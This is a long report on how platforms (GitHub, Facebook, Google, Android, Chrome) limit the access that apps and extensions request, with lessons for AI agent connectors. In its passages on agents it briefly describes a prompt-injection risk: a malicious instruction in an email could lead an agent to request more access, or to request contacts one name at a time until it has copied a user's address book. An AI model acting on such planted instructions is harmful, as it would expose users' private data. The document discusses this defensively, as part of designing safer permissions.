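GitHub Apps already let users choose repositories. In October 2022, GitHub extended the same permissions to personal access tokens. The new "fine-grained" tokens offered more than 50 permissions, each of which a user could set to no access, read, or read and write. A user can create a token that can read the issues in one private repository but not its code. That is almost exactly the access an agent needs to summarise those issues, except that every fine-grained token can also read public repositories.

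By March 2025, millions of people had used GitHub's new fine-grained tokens, according to its *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025), but that doesn't show what share of all tokens are fine-grained. The nearest evidence comes from leaks. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), by GitGuardian, which sells leak detection, examined GitHub tokens that developers had exposed in public and found that 96% had write access and 95% had full access to repositories.

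Leaked tokens are a poor sample, since careful developers probably leak fewer and choose narrower ones. But 41% of leaked keys for GitLab, a site similar to GitHub, were read-only. This is only a hint that many developers will take read-only access when it is simple to choose, since the two sites' users may differ in other ways. To get read-only access on GitHub, developers have to switch to a different kind of token and pick from a long list of permissions.

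The broad scope survives partly because the narrow permissions can't replace it everywhere. By mid-2026, GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* listed six major gaps in fine-grained tokens, five of which GitHub had acknowledged in March 2025. For example, one token can't cover several organisations, and outside collaborators can't use fine-grained tokens on an organisation's repositories at all. If the organisation's owners block classic tokens, those collaborators have no personal token that works there.

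Developers also request broad scopes for convenience. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens whenever possible, but it tells users of classic tokens to select `repo` for command-line access. GitGuardian observes that developers short of time often grant every permission "just to get things done", intending to tighten access later. A developer whose application requests `repo` faces no penalty for the unneeded access, and so has little reason to revisit the request.

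### Facebook withdrew some permissions and reviewed others

Until 2014, an app on Facebook could ask a user for data about the user's friends, such as their photos, even though the friends had not agreed to share it. Facebook announced on 30 April 2014 that it would end this. Spehar (2014) wrote in *The New Facebook Login and Graph API 2.0* that people were "often surprised when a friend shares their information with an app". Under the new rules, people could share only their own data, and they could decline individual items an app requested. Facebook would review any permission beyond the public profile, email address and friend list. New apps could use the new system immediately, while existing apps had a year to switch.

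By the deadline, Facebook had reviewed more than 40,000 apps. *What to Expect on April 30* (Cross, 2015) reports that those using the new login requested 50% fewer permissions on average. The share of people who completed the login rose by 11 percentage points. The number of permissions requested fell partly because apps could no longer request those covering friends. Facebook had also redesigned the login screen, so shorter requests may explain only some of the extra logins.

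Still, these figures give vendors a reason to ask for less. A survey by Li and colleagues also supports narrower requests. Its 96 participants considered three apps, each shown with either the usual broad request or a request for only the data the app needed. When Zoom requested full access to their calendar, 42.5% said they would be unlikely to grant it, compared with 12.0% for the limited request. People may be less careful with a real consent screen than in a survey. But if a narrow scope covers what most users do, a vendor can request it once, without having to choose between one broad prompt and several narrow ones.

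Facebook's change did not affect data that apps had already collected. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of them were only friends of people who had taken the quiz. The quiz had collected the data before the 2015 deadline, and Facebook could not retrieve the copies by withdrawing the permission.

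Facebook responded by pausing its app review and promising to investigate every app that had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 change (Archibong, 2018, *Facebook Platform Changes in Development*). It also began to review requests for the friend list, which it had exempted in 2014. Facebook later sorted its permissions into three levels. Apps could get a name, email address and profile picture without review, but for the most sensitive data the developer had to pass a review, verify its business and sign a contract.

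### Google made broad access expensive

In 2018, Google reviewed what outside developers could access in its users' accounts and phones, and its *Project Strobe* announced the first results that October. Google would now let only apps that directly improved email, such as mail programs, backup services and productivity tools, request Gmail data from personal accounts. It also promised to enforce an existing rule that apps request no more access than their features need. For instance, an app that only sends mail could not request permission to read it.

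The new rules covered eight Gmail scopes, which Google calls "restricted". Developers who did not apply for review by 15 February 2019 would lose the ability to add users a week later and all existing access at the end of March. Apps that kept Gmail data on a server also had to pass a security assessment by an outside firm. According to *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem* (Wen, 2018), developers paid $15,000 to $75,000 or more for the assessment, whether or not the app passed. Apps that stored data only on the user's device needed only a check for malicious software. Google's *Restricted scope verification* now requires apps that can reach restricted data through a server to repeat the assessment every year.

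Smith (2019) announced in *Update on Project Strobe* that Google would extend the policy to Google Drive early in 2020. Apps would normally get access only to specific files, and Google would verify any public app that needed more.

### Requesting permissions as users need them

An app can also start with little access and request each scope when the user first needs it. Google calls this incremental authorization, and its OAuth service can combine each new scope with those the user has already granted. On GitHub, an app can send the user back to the approval screen, which shows how the new request differs from the old one. Step-up authorization in the Model Context Protocol applies the same idea to agents.

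This works only if the service offers fine scopes. With `repo`, an app that can read private code can also change it. Developers must also choose to request permissions in stages. Li and colleagues give the example of Zoom, which requests permission to read and change a user's Google calendar at installation, though it needs to change the calendar only when the user schedules a meeting. As part of Project Strobe, Google announced that apps would have to show each permission in its own dialog, so a user could share a calendar but refuse access to Drive.

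Permissions that users grant in stages also accumulate, a problem known as scope creep. When someone lets an app edit a document once, the app can usually edit documents from then on. Li and colleagues note that most services cancel an app's access only after six months of disuse, and that a few never cancel it. An app that syncs every night will never reach that limit, even if its user has forgotten about it.

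### Did finer scopes or higher costs move developers?

Drive is the best comparison because Google offered a finer scope there long before its new policy made full access harder to keep. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) describes how an app could already request access either to all of a user's files or, through a scope called `drive.file`, to individual files. The new policy left both options in place.

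Some developers then gave up the broad scope. The maker of one task-management app rewrote it to use `drive.file` and so avoided the assessment. JotterPad's *CASA 3 Replacing Google Drive Sync with Google Drive App Data* explains that the writing app stopped syncing with users' Drive folders and moved to a storage area for its own data, because the assessment cost far more than subscriptions could support.

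Gmail's rules also made the developer of GMass, a tool for sending bulk email, willing to manage with less access. When Google required an assessment, he asked whether he could avoid it by requesting fewer scopes, but Google refused, according to GMass' *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit*.

The largest measured effect comes from Android, where Google mostly limited access to text messages and call logs to the phone's default apps for calls and messages. Smith reports that the number of apps with this access fell by more than 98%, and that apps could keep their main functions by switching to less sensitive permissions or dropping minor features. This restriction was closer to a ban than a fee. Smith gives no comparable figure for Gmail or Drive, so these announcements don't show how many developers the fee influenced.

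Finer scopes seem to have had less effect on GitHub, where the broad scope remained free to use, though the evidence from leaked tokens is weak. Facebook's 50% fall came after it withdrew some permissions and reviewed requests for others. The three histories suggest that developers give up broad access when keeping it becomes difficult or costly, and that offering a narrower option often isn't enough.

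Raising the cost of broad scopes works badly when no narrower scope can do the job. The `drive.file` scope limits an app to files that it created or that the user picked for it. In *kio-gdrive changes needed to conform to new Google requirements*, developers who connect the KDE desktop to Drive conclude that this scope doesn't help a program that syncs files. They had to apply for the broad scope or lose access. JotterPad's users were left with a narrower connection and lost the syncing they had before.

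The cost has not ended excessive requests either, since most of the apps Li and colleagues examined still asked for more access than they needed. Those were workplace apps, however, and the 2018 rules exempted apps whose users all had workplace accounts.

### What the rules cost small developers

The assessment fee rises with an app's size and complexity, but even the minimum is a heavy burden for a small company. A $15,000 fee works out to $15 per user for an app with 1,000 users, and 1.5 cents per user for an app with a million. In The Register's *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes* (2019), James Ivings, whose company made a tool for unsubscribing from mailing lists, said the fee might force the company to close. He also objected that developers had only two approved assessors to choose from. Google had added a third by October 2019, according to GMass.

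Drive's rules had similar effects. iA, which makes a writing app, estimated in a passage quoted by Gruber (2024) that a yearly assessment would cost one to two months of revenue, including staff time. It froze development of the app's Android version. Transloadit, whose software lets websites accept files from Drive, reports in *Navigating Google's API changes* (2025) that it could not afford to keep complying. Google blocked its app, and its customers' users began to see errors.

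The assessments were more useful to some developers than to others. On the first day of GMass's assessment, the testers found a critical flaw of a kind that can let attackers run their own commands on a database, and the developer fixed it that evening. Panic, which makes the file-transfer program Transmit, spent more than a week repairing the scanning software Google had provided, and the scan then found no problems, according to its account in *Panic Drops Google Drive Access* (2024). Google later withdrew the option to self-scan and told Panic to pay one of Google's partners for the review. Panic removed Drive from Transmit instead.

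In both cases, the assessment tested how well the app protected data. Google checks separately whether an app needs the scopes it requests, so a company with excellent security can still have far more access than it needs. If the scope check is lenient, a large company can pay the fee and keep access it doesn't need, while a small one that needs the broad scope but can't afford the fee has to leave.

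Some developers also found ways around the review. Akeeba's *Google Drive integration changes* advises users of its backup software to register their own Google app and leave it unpublished, which lets the app keep the broad scope without review for up to 100 accounts. The developer of GMass relied on the same limit for a smaller app that earned no money. Because of the fee, some apps kept broad access without the security check meant to make it safer.

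Developers also complained that the rules favoured the platforms' own products. When Wen announced the Gmail fee, he encouraged developers to move to Gmail Add-ons, Google's system for running other companies' tools inside Gmail. Google had a privacy reason for this, because an add-on shares email with its developer only when the user takes an action. But developers who moved would depend more on Google, and the fee applied only to third-party apps, not to Google's own mail products.

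Facebook faced a similar complaint after 2014, when it stopped showing apps a user's full list of friends and showed only those who also used the app. A developers' petition, *Allow developers to access the list of friends*, objected that Facebook's new way of inviting other friends worked only for games that ran inside Facebook ("canvas" games). Facebook (2018) later withdrew that feature from web games too.

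These cases show that the rules gave the platforms' products an advantage, but not that this was the purpose. Google's fees went to the assessors, and Facebook had good reason to protect people who had never agreed to share their data. The Register criticizes platforms more generally for being able to change such rules at any time without neutral oversight.

Ivings wanted Google to offer finer scopes instead of charging for broad ones. He cited GitHub as the model because its apps could request a permission as specific as editing a file. That description fits GitHub Apps better than GitHub's OAuth apps, which still needed the `repo` scope to access private code.

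## What did mobile app permissions show?

On a phone, the company that makes the operating system defines the permissions, designs the screens on which users approve them and usually runs the main app store. In Android's 18 years, Google has used all three kinds of control to respond to apps that request too much access.

### From one list at installation to questions during use

Android 2.2, released in 2010, divided access into 134 permissions, such as reading the user's contacts or sending text messages. Developers declared the permissions each app needed, and a user who pressed "Download" saw them in a list. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues explain in *Android Permissions* (2012) that Google did not review apps and relied on this list to warn users about intrusive apps.

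Apple reviewed iPhone apps before selling them and showed no such list. The iPhone prompted users for permission when an app first tried to use their location, and in 2012 iOS 6 added prompts for contacts, calendars and photos.

Android 6.0 adopted a similar approach in 2015. Apps now had to ask for permissions while running, usually when they first needed them, and users could refuse without uninstalling the app. Users granted or refused permissions in whole groups, such as Contacts or Storage (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019, *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps*). The timing was better, but allowing access to Contacts still gave an app access to the entire address book.

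For three years, developers could delay the switch and keep asking for blanket consent at installation if their apps went without Android's newest features (Mayya and Viswanathan, *Delaying Informed Consent*, 2019). That option largely ended in November 2018, when Google began requiring updates to existing apps to target Android 8.0 or later (Google, 2018).

Later versions of Android and iOS made permissions narrower and shorter-lived. Android 11 (2020) let users grant one-time access to location, the camera or the microphone, and it withdrew permissions from apps that had not been opened for several months. Android 12 (2021) let users share an approximate location instead of a precise one. Apple had added one-time location access to the iPhone in 2019 and approximate location in 2020.

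### Few people read the list

Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether the list of permissions shown at installation worked as a warning. In September 2011, they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. A month later, they watched 25 people in a laboratory choose and install an app on their own phones. In each study, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% did not know permissions existed.

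Users also understood permissions poorly. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 3% got all three right. The scoring was strict, since some questions had two correct answers. The researchers discovered only afterwards that any Android app could view and edit the photo library without permission, which changed the correct answer to their camera question.

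The list did influence some people. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that this minority could protect everyone else by complaining in reviews. That could work for an app because its surplus permissions are much the same for all users. It would work less well for a connector, because a tool one person never needs may be the reason another installed it.

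### Developers often asked by mistake

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011), examined developers by comparing the permissions that 940 apps requested with those their code could use. Android's documentation gave the permission requirements for only 78 methods (operations that an app can call), so the researchers first modified Android to record its permission checks. They found 1,259 methods that needed a permission.

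About a third of the apps requested at least one permission that their code could not use. Of these over-privileged apps, among those the researchers' software could fully analyse, 56% had only one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

Many of the extra permissions were evidently mistakes. An app needs no camera permission if it opens the phone's own camera app to take a picture. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% took pictures this way. Other developers chose permissions whose names sounded relevant, copied wrong advice from message boards or forgot to delete a permission they had used for testing.

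Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege but failing because the documentation was bad. They also noticed that developers had a reason to request too much on purpose, because Android did not automatically install updates that requested more permissions. A developer who might need the camera next year could avoid delaying that update by requesting access now. The study did not measure how many developers did this. Connector vendors have the same reason to avoid asking twice.

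These results support careless development as an explanation for excess access, alongside vendors' incentives. But this study, like Ma and colleagues' study of database connectors, measured what the code needed. If a flashlight app contained code that read the user's location, the location permission counted as necessary.

### Advertising code shared the app's permissions

Some of that code came from other companies. A free app often includes an advertising library, which is ready-made software that fetches advertisements and reports on the people who see them. Android ran the library as part of the app, with the app's permissions. A user who let a weather app read their location also let the advertising company's code read it.

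Libraries could also lead apps to request more permissions. Peddinti and colleagues explain that well-meaning developers may not realise they can leave out some of the permissions a library lists. They cite a 2019 study by Mhaidli, Zou and Schaub, which found that developers chose advertising libraries for popularity and ease of use, mostly kept the default settings, and felt unable to do anything about the risks.

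The incentive is clearer in advertising than in developers' mistakes, because location data can make an ad more valuable even if the app has no use for it. In 2013, the maker of a popular Android flashlight app settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived users about sharing their location with advertising networks. But a developer who accepts a library's defaults may gain nothing from the extra permission and may not know about it. A vendor that builds a connector with a ready-made generator could pass on excess access in the same way.

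### What happened when Google told developers that rivals asked for less

In August 2017, Google began warning developers about unusual permissions. Its software used app descriptions and users' browsing in the store to find 150 to 200 similar apps for each app. If fewer than 1% of them used a permission that the app requested, the developer saw a warning in a report on the app's automated tests. Google raised the threshold to 3% in September 2018. Developers could publish despite the warning.

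By February 2019, Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps, and 59% of those apps had dropped at least one permission. Peddinti and colleagues, who worked at Google, compared the warned apps with two other groups.

| Apps | Dropped at least one permission | Permissions dropped per app |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual permissions, developer warned | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual permissions, developer not warned | 45% | 1.7 |
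| No unusual permissions | 9% | 0.3 |

The fair comparison is with the 45%, which leaves a difference of 14 percentage points. The warning may not explain all of that difference, because Google did not assign developers to the groups at random. The unwarned developers were those who did not receive the test report, and developers who have their apps tested may be more careful anyway.

The 59% also includes removals of permissions that no warning had mentioned. Developers removed only 5,725 of the 28,446 permissions that Google had flagged, so at most 30% of the warned apps lost a flagged permission. They removed the permission to list the accounts on a phone from 65% of the apps where Google had flagged it, but the camera permission from only 7%. Developers also removed 45,866 permissions that Google had not flagged from the warned apps, perhaps because the warning prompted some of them to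 check the whole list for the first time.

The warning also told developers that unnecessary permissions "can affect your app's visibility on Google Play". Developers might have responded to the comparison with rivals, to this hint of a penalty or to both. The study cannot separate these effects, so it does not prove that information alone changes behaviour.

Like the study of Microsoft 365 apps by Longo and colleagues, this method also misses any excess that is common among similar apps.

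### The hard rule on text messages and call logs

Google next tried a mandatory rule, introduced in October 2018, that let only a phone's default apps access text messages and call logs, with few exceptions. Text messages often contain login codes, and a call log shows whom a person talks to and when.

Developers had 90 days to remove the permissions or submit a form explaining why they needed them. According to *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* (Bankhead, 2019), reviewers considered how important the permission was to the app's core function, whether an average user would understand why the app needed it, what could go wrong if every app of that type had it, and whether a narrower alternative existed.

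Apps could often do the same task with less access. An app that read text messages only to find its own login code could instead use a system feature that gave it just that code. An app that sent invitations could write the message and open the user's messaging app, leaving the user to press "Send".

According to *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* (Ahn, 2020), the 2% of apps that kept their access needed the data for their core function. The other 98% include apps that never needed access, apps that switched to a narrower alternative and apps that lost a feature people relied on, so losing access doesn't mean an app had no good use for the data.

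Cerberus, an app for finding lost phones, belonged to the last group. Its users could text a stolen phone that had no internet connection and make it respond. Google refused the app an exception, and Cerberus removed the feature along with several others, according to Android Police's *Google's new SMS and call permission policy is crippling apps* (2019). XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* explains that ACR, a call recorder, used the call log to match each recording to a phone number. The new rule prohibited that too.

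Google's review sometimes went wrong. Android Police reported that Google had rejected many small apps that qualified for its published exceptions. In February 2019, the developer of Titanium Backup said that Google had suspended the app after the developer removed the permissions and then repeatedly tried to get past a form that would not go away. SlashGear's *Popular Titanium Backup Android App Gets Booted From Google Play Store* quotes the developer asking whether anyone knew somebody at Google.

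Tasker fared better, and its case is the closest to that of an AI agent. Tasker lets people write their own automations. One user might have it read messages aloud while driving, and another might have it silence the phone after a certain call. Its developer could not say in advance which messages the app would need, because that depended on the user. The rule would have removed these functions in January 2019. In November 2018, Google added "Task automation" to its list of exceptions, according to an update to Android Central's *Tasker to lose SMS and call functionality in January 2019* (2018).

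Google could either break a general-purpose tool or give it full access, and it chose full access. A rule that bases access on an app's purpose provides no way to grant partial access to an app meant to do whatever the user wants.

### Handing over one item

Asking for permission at the time of use, or wording the request better, often doesn't reduce how much access an app gets. Suppose someone with 300 contacts wants to invite two friends to a game. If the game asks for access to contacts and the user agrees, it can read all 300, which is 298 more than it needs.

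A picker limits a game's access to the contacts the user chooses. The game asks Android to open a list of contacts, which belongs to the system, so the game cannot see it. If the user taps two names, Android gives the game only those two. Choosing the friends grants access, so the user never answers a question about permissions. Felt, Ha and colleagues mention an early proposal for this approach by Roesner and others, who called it user-driven access control.

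Google introduced its photo picker with Android 13 in 2022, and the contact picker followed in Android 17. The contact picker can also limit which details an app receives. Walker (2026), in *Contact Picker*, explains that an app can request phone numbers alone, for example, and that its access to the chosen contacts is temporary. Because access is temporary, Walker advises developers to save the data immediately. An app can therefore still keep a copy, and the picker has no control over what happens to it afterwards.

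The same approach can work when an app needs to change data. An Android app that wants to add a contact can fill in the details and pass them to the contacts app, where the user saves them, so the first app needs no permission to change contacts. Android has long allowed this, just as it allowed apps to use the camera app, but an app could still request permission to change every contact. Schenck (2026) warns in *Android is locking down permissions* that an app with that permission could replace the phone numbers of a user's relatives with a scammer's. Google plans to make apps built for Android 18 change contacts one at a time through the contacts app unless they need to edit in bulk, which will require a separate permission.

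Some apps did not adopt pickers voluntarily, and Google eventually required them. Since May 2025, an app on Google Play may request access to all photos only if the picker cannot support its core function, as with a gallery app. Google says a similar rule for contacts will take effect on 27 January 2027. Developers using OAuth likewise tended to give up broad scopes once keeping them became difficult. The picker rules also address part of the complaint about the text-message rule, because developers who lose the broad permission can use a picker instead.

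### Which lessons apply to agents

Pickers suit an agent when the user knows which item the task concerns. Someone who wants a contract summarized can upload the file to the chat, and the agent needs no connector. The user can also pick a container, such as a folder or, with a GitHub App, a repository.

But people often use an agent because they don't know where something is. If the task is to find the email in which a landlord promised to repair the boiler, a picker would make the user do the search. For other tasks, the access needed only becomes clear during the work. An agent fixing a failed build, for example, may discover that the fault is in a second repository. For such tasks, the agent needs either broad access from the start or a way to ask for more.

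Users also have a harder time judging an agent's request for more access than a phone app's. When a phone app asks to use the camera, the user has usually just tapped a camera button and knows why. An agent's request follows a decision by the model, perhaps twenty steps into a job, and a malicious instruction in an email could have caused it. The user therefore can't infer much from the timing about whether the request is reasonable.

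The method for changing one contact works well for single actions with lasting effects. An agent can draft an email and leave the user to send it from their own mail program, so the agent needs no permission to send. This doesn't work when the user is asleep, or when there are forty emails and the user starts sending them without reading them.

Android withdraws unused permissions without needing information about the task, so the approach should transfer easily to agent connectors. A host can track which tools an agent has called and could switch off those unused for several months. The user would occasionally have to restore one. The withdrawal would have to cover the token's scopes as well as the tool list, or the access would remain.

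The tests for excess permissions are harder to apply to connectors. Felt and colleagues could show that a permission was useless to everyone who installed an app, because the app's code was fixed. A researcher can also check a connector's code, but can't tell from it what users will ask for. Google's core-function test has the same weakness, as the exception for Tasker showed.

The new contacts rule raises this problem again for AI. Developers who want access to the whole address book must explain why on a form, and Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives* lists "Personal assistants" among the uses they can select. It describes these as AI-driven agents that need "deep access" to contacts for commands such as "Send an email to". Selecting a listed use does not guarantee approval, since the form also lists inviting a particular person, which Google says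 should not normally require the permission.

Yet an assistant that emails Anna needs only Anna's address. Android could use the name the user gave to select and return that one contact. But it would have to take the name directly from the user. If the model supplied the name, an agent acting on a malicious instruction could request one name after another until it had copied the whole address book.

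## What did browser extension stores show?

A browser extension is a program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or checking grammar. Its developer lists the permissions it needs in a file called the manifest. Some permissions cover browser functions, such as reading the browsing history. Others, called host permissions, cover websites, and a developer can request access to one site, several or all.

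An extension with access to all websites can read and change almost any page the user opens. It can read their email and bank balance, and copy a password as they type it. With one more permission, it can also take cookies, the small pieces of data that sites use to recognise signed-in users. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) tested this with a cookie manager that secretly sent cookies to a server. Copying the stolen cookies into a fresh browser gave access to the researchers' own test accounts at sites including Google, Amazon and Facebook without a password. Such an extension reaches every service where the user is signed in, whereas a typical connector reaches only one.

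### Why so many extensions request every site

Some extensions need access to every page. An ad blocker has to work on whatever page the user opens next, and so does a password manager that fills in forms automatically. Other extensions could manage with less. *Apples and Oranges* (Jana, Erlingsson and Ion, 2015) gives the example of an extension that translates web pages. The obvious design puts a "translate" button on every page, which requires access to every page. If the user instead highlighted some text and chose "translate" from a menu, the extension would receive only that text.

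The second design takes more thought and better knowledge of Chrome. Jana and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that developers have few incentives to make the effort, because users nearly always accept what an extension requests. They looked at three extensions that notified people about events on Facebook. One requested the browsing history, another data from facebook.com, and the third data from every site.

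### Google's rules for the Chrome Web Store

Google announced its single-purpose policy for Chrome extensions in December 2013, and applied it to new extensions immediately and to existing ones from July 2014. The Chromium Blog's *Keeping Chrome Extensions Simple* (2013) explained that extensions with many features cluttered the browser and slowed it down, and that users could not always tell which extension had caused a change. These reasons had little to do with security. Google's *Program Policies* still require "a single purpose that is narrow and easy to understand" and forbid "bundles of unrelated functionality". For example, an email notifier that also collects news breaks the rule, and its developer should instead publish two extensions that users can install and remove separately.

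Splitting a bundle this way can reduce the access each extension holds. But a narrow purpose can still require broad access, as an ad blocker's does. The policy probably helps more by giving reviewers a purpose to judge permissions against. It also makes an extension easier to compare with similar ones, which is how Jana and colleagues look for excess permissions. The same comparison would work poorly for connectors, which have no such rule and often serve many purposes.

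A newer rule makes splitting slightly harder. In August 2026, Google limited publishers to two extensions by default because submissions had surged. Publishers who already had more could keep them, and most requests for a higher limit get an immediate response, according to *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026).

In 2019, Google added a rule that Chrome extensions must use the "minimum set of permissions necessary", as Kastrenakes reported in *Google Chrome extensions will be required to minimize access to user data*. Google began enforcing it on 15 October that year, according to its *Updated Privacy Policy & Secure Handling Requirements*. If several permissions would work, the current policy requires developers to request "those with the least access to data or functionality". It also prohibits them from trying to "future proof" their products by requesting permissions for features they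 have not yet built.

Chrome also lets users overrule the developer by choosing whether an extension runs on all sites, only on the current site, or only when they click it (Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues, *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, 2022). Google planned to go further alongside Manifest V3, the version of its extension system introduced in 2020. Chrome Unboxed reported that users, rather than developers, would decide which websites an extension could access. But an extension that requests access to all sites normally gets it at installation, and users have to know about the setting to revoke it. When the cookie researchers tested Firefox in 2024, it withheld website access from Manifest V3 extensions until they asked the user again. The researchers doubted this would stop an attacker, whose extension would probably look like a legitimate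 service.

### How asking for approval again encourages broad requests

If an extension update needs more access than the user has approved, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. This protects users, but it also gives developers a reason to request too much access at the start.

Suppose a developer makes an extension that saves recipes from three cooking websites, and thinks it might one day work on any site.

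1. If the developer requests only the three sites, users see a warning about those three and install the extension.
2. A year later, the developer adds the feature and requests all sites. Chrome finds a warning that users have not accepted and disables the extension for everyone who installed it.
3. Some users refuse, and others never notice the request. The developer loses both groups, including people who were happy with the three original sites.
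4. If the developer had requested all sites at the start, users would have seen one warning when they were already keen to install the extension. The later update would have gone through without interruption.

Heule, Rifkin and colleagues (2015) say in *The Most Dangerous Code in the Browser* that developers often request more access than their extensions need because approval prompts irritate users, though the researchers did not measure how many developers do this. Felt and colleagues noticed the same incentive on Android.

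Two details of Chrome's design strengthen the incentive. First, Chrome compares warnings rather than permissions, according to *Extension Permissions*, a technical document about Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. A broad warning can cover a narrower one. For example, Google's *Permission warning guidelines* explain that if an extension already has access to all sites, Chrome shows no separate warning for `tabs`, a permission that reveals the addresses and titles of open tabs. The recipe developer who requested access to all sites could therefore add `tabs` later without asking anyone.

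Chrome also keeps a user's approval of a permission after the extension stops requesting it. If version 1 requests a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 requests it again, people who installed version 1 see no new warning. A developer could therefore request a permission once and use the approval in a later version.

Developers have good reason to fear that an update will disable their extensions. According to Chromium's document, Chrome notifies the user when this happens, but a developer answering a question in *"This item has been disabled in Chrome" during latest Chrome update* (2021) complained that Chrome disabled extensions silently. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, Idrees (2025) reported that an update had disabled an extension for all its users even though it requested no new permissions. Idrees may have overlooked a change that triggered a warning,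 but a developer with that experience might well request every permission in advance next time.

The rule against future-proofing bars developers from requesting permissions their extensions don't yet use. A reviewer can catch a permission that the code never uses, but a developer could get around this check by adding a minor feature that uses it.

### Optional permissions and activeTab

Developers can avoid the problem by making a permission optional. They still list it in the manifest, but the extension requests it when the user turns on the feature that needs it. Google's *Declare permissions and warn users* uses the example of `topSites`, which gives access to the user's most visited sites. A user who refuses loses that feature but keeps the rest of the extension. Adding an optional permission in an update never disables the extension.

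Asking for permissions later is therefore much less risky for the developer than in the earlier example of a connector with 40 tools, where every refusal lost a user. It also helps at installation, since Google's *Protect user privacy* says users are more likely to install an extension with few warnings.

Optional permissions don't make requests narrower, however. Heule and colleagues complained that these permissions often covered far more than the feature needed. An extension can wait until the user needs a feature and still request access to every website. Access also lasts after the task that prompted it. Even if the extension gives up an optional permission, Chrome lets it regain the permission without prompting the user again.

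The `activeTab` permission limits how much an extension can access and for how long. When the user clicks the extension, Chrome gives it access to the page in the current tab until the user closes the tab or moves to another page. A translation extension could use it to translate one page without being able to read any others. Chrome shows no permission warning for `activeTab`, so developers who choose it avoid a prompt that might put users off.

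Like Android's contact picker, `activeTab` works only when the user can select the right item. An extension that has to act before the user clicks, such as an ad blocker, can't rely on it. An extension that searches all the user's open tabs for a lost article can't either.

### Did the rules reduce broad access?

Researchers have counted permissions in the Chrome Web Store several times, but measured different things. One of the earliest studies, *A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* (2014), compared the permissions that extensions requested with those their code used. The most recent figures come from LayerX's *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2026*, which draws on more than a million company devices. LayerX sells extension monitoring and devised its own ratings of how powerful permissions are.

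| Source | Extensions studied | What the source counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Security Analysis of Browser Extensions* | A sample, by 2014 | Requested more permissions than the code used | Almost half |
| Heule and colleagues | The 500 most popular, April 2015 | Warned that they could read and change data on all websites | 71% |
| Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues | 136,018, December 2019 | Requested at least one permission the code did not appear to use | 59.2% |
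| *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* | 119,152, March 2024 | Requested access to all websites, or to all of one type (HTTP or HTTPS) | 35.3% |
| LayerX | Extensions in use at companies, 2026 | Held permissions that LayerX rates high or critical | 75% |

The apparent fall from 71% to 35.3% doesn't show that the rules worked, because the two figures cover different sets of extensions. The first covers only popular extensions, which request more access. Among the top 50 in 2015, 88% showed the warning. The second covers the whole store, including thousands of extensions that hardly anyone uses. In the same 2024 data, 35.6% of Firefox extensions requested broad access, nearly the same share as in Chrome, although Google's rules don't apply to Firefox's store. That comparison is imperfect because some developers publish the same extension in both stores.

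Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues came closest to testing the 2019 rule. They collected their extensions about two months after Google began enforcing it, then repeated the analysis six months later and found nothing new. If the rule had quickly pushed developers to remove unused permissions, the second analysis should have shown it. But they had no measurement from before the rule, and many extensions rarely change. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that developers had never updated 60% of the store's extensions.

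The 59.2% could also be too high or too low. The software could miss a permission that an extension used through code that was disguised or assembled while running, and it treated optional permissions like required ones. On the other hand, it counted an extension that requested only access to websites as compliant, however many it requested, so the figure is of almost no use for judging access to all sites.

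Many of the unused permissions were powerful. Of 18,991 extensions that requested access to cookies, 12,174 had no code that appeared to use it. Some requests were probably mistakes. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues suspect that the name `tabs` confuses developers, because more than 80 functions and events for managing tabs work without it. The 2014 study also attributed most of the excess, usually one or two permissions, to carelessness. Felt and colleagues found a similar pattern on Android.

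Google tightened its policy again in 2026. From 1 August, extensions may collect only data that is "strictly necessary" for their disclosed purpose, and developers must tell users if they change how they handle data after installation (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). None of these studies is recent enough to show whether the change has made a difference.

### When an extension changes hands

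Extensions update automatically and keep the permissions users have already granted. If a developer sells an extension, the buyer therefore gets the same access to its users' browsers. The more access the developer requested, the more useful the purchase is to an attacker.

QuickLens, a Chrome extension with about 7,000 users, went up for sale in October 2025, two days after its publication. Its listed owner changed on 1 February 2026, and a malicious update followed on 17 February, according to The Hacker News (2026). The extension still did what users had installed it for, but it also removed security protections from every page they loaded and contacted an outside server every five minutes. TechRepublic's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* reports that QuickLens had held the store's "Featured" badge.

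The update also expanded the extension's permissions. Chrome would have asked users to approve the extension again only if the new permissions triggered a warning they had not already accepted. Developers who request broad access early to avoid that prompt also weaken users' protection against whoever controls the extension later. An extension limited to `activeTab` would give a new owner access only to the pages where users clicked it.

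Other harmful extensions have spread much further. ThaiCERT's *Warning for Chrome and Edge Users* (2025) describes extensions with 4.3 million downloads that recorded browsing history, searches and cookies, and fetched new instructions every hour. It cites experts who blame automatic updates, because most stores check an extension more rigorously when the developer first submits it than when it is updated.

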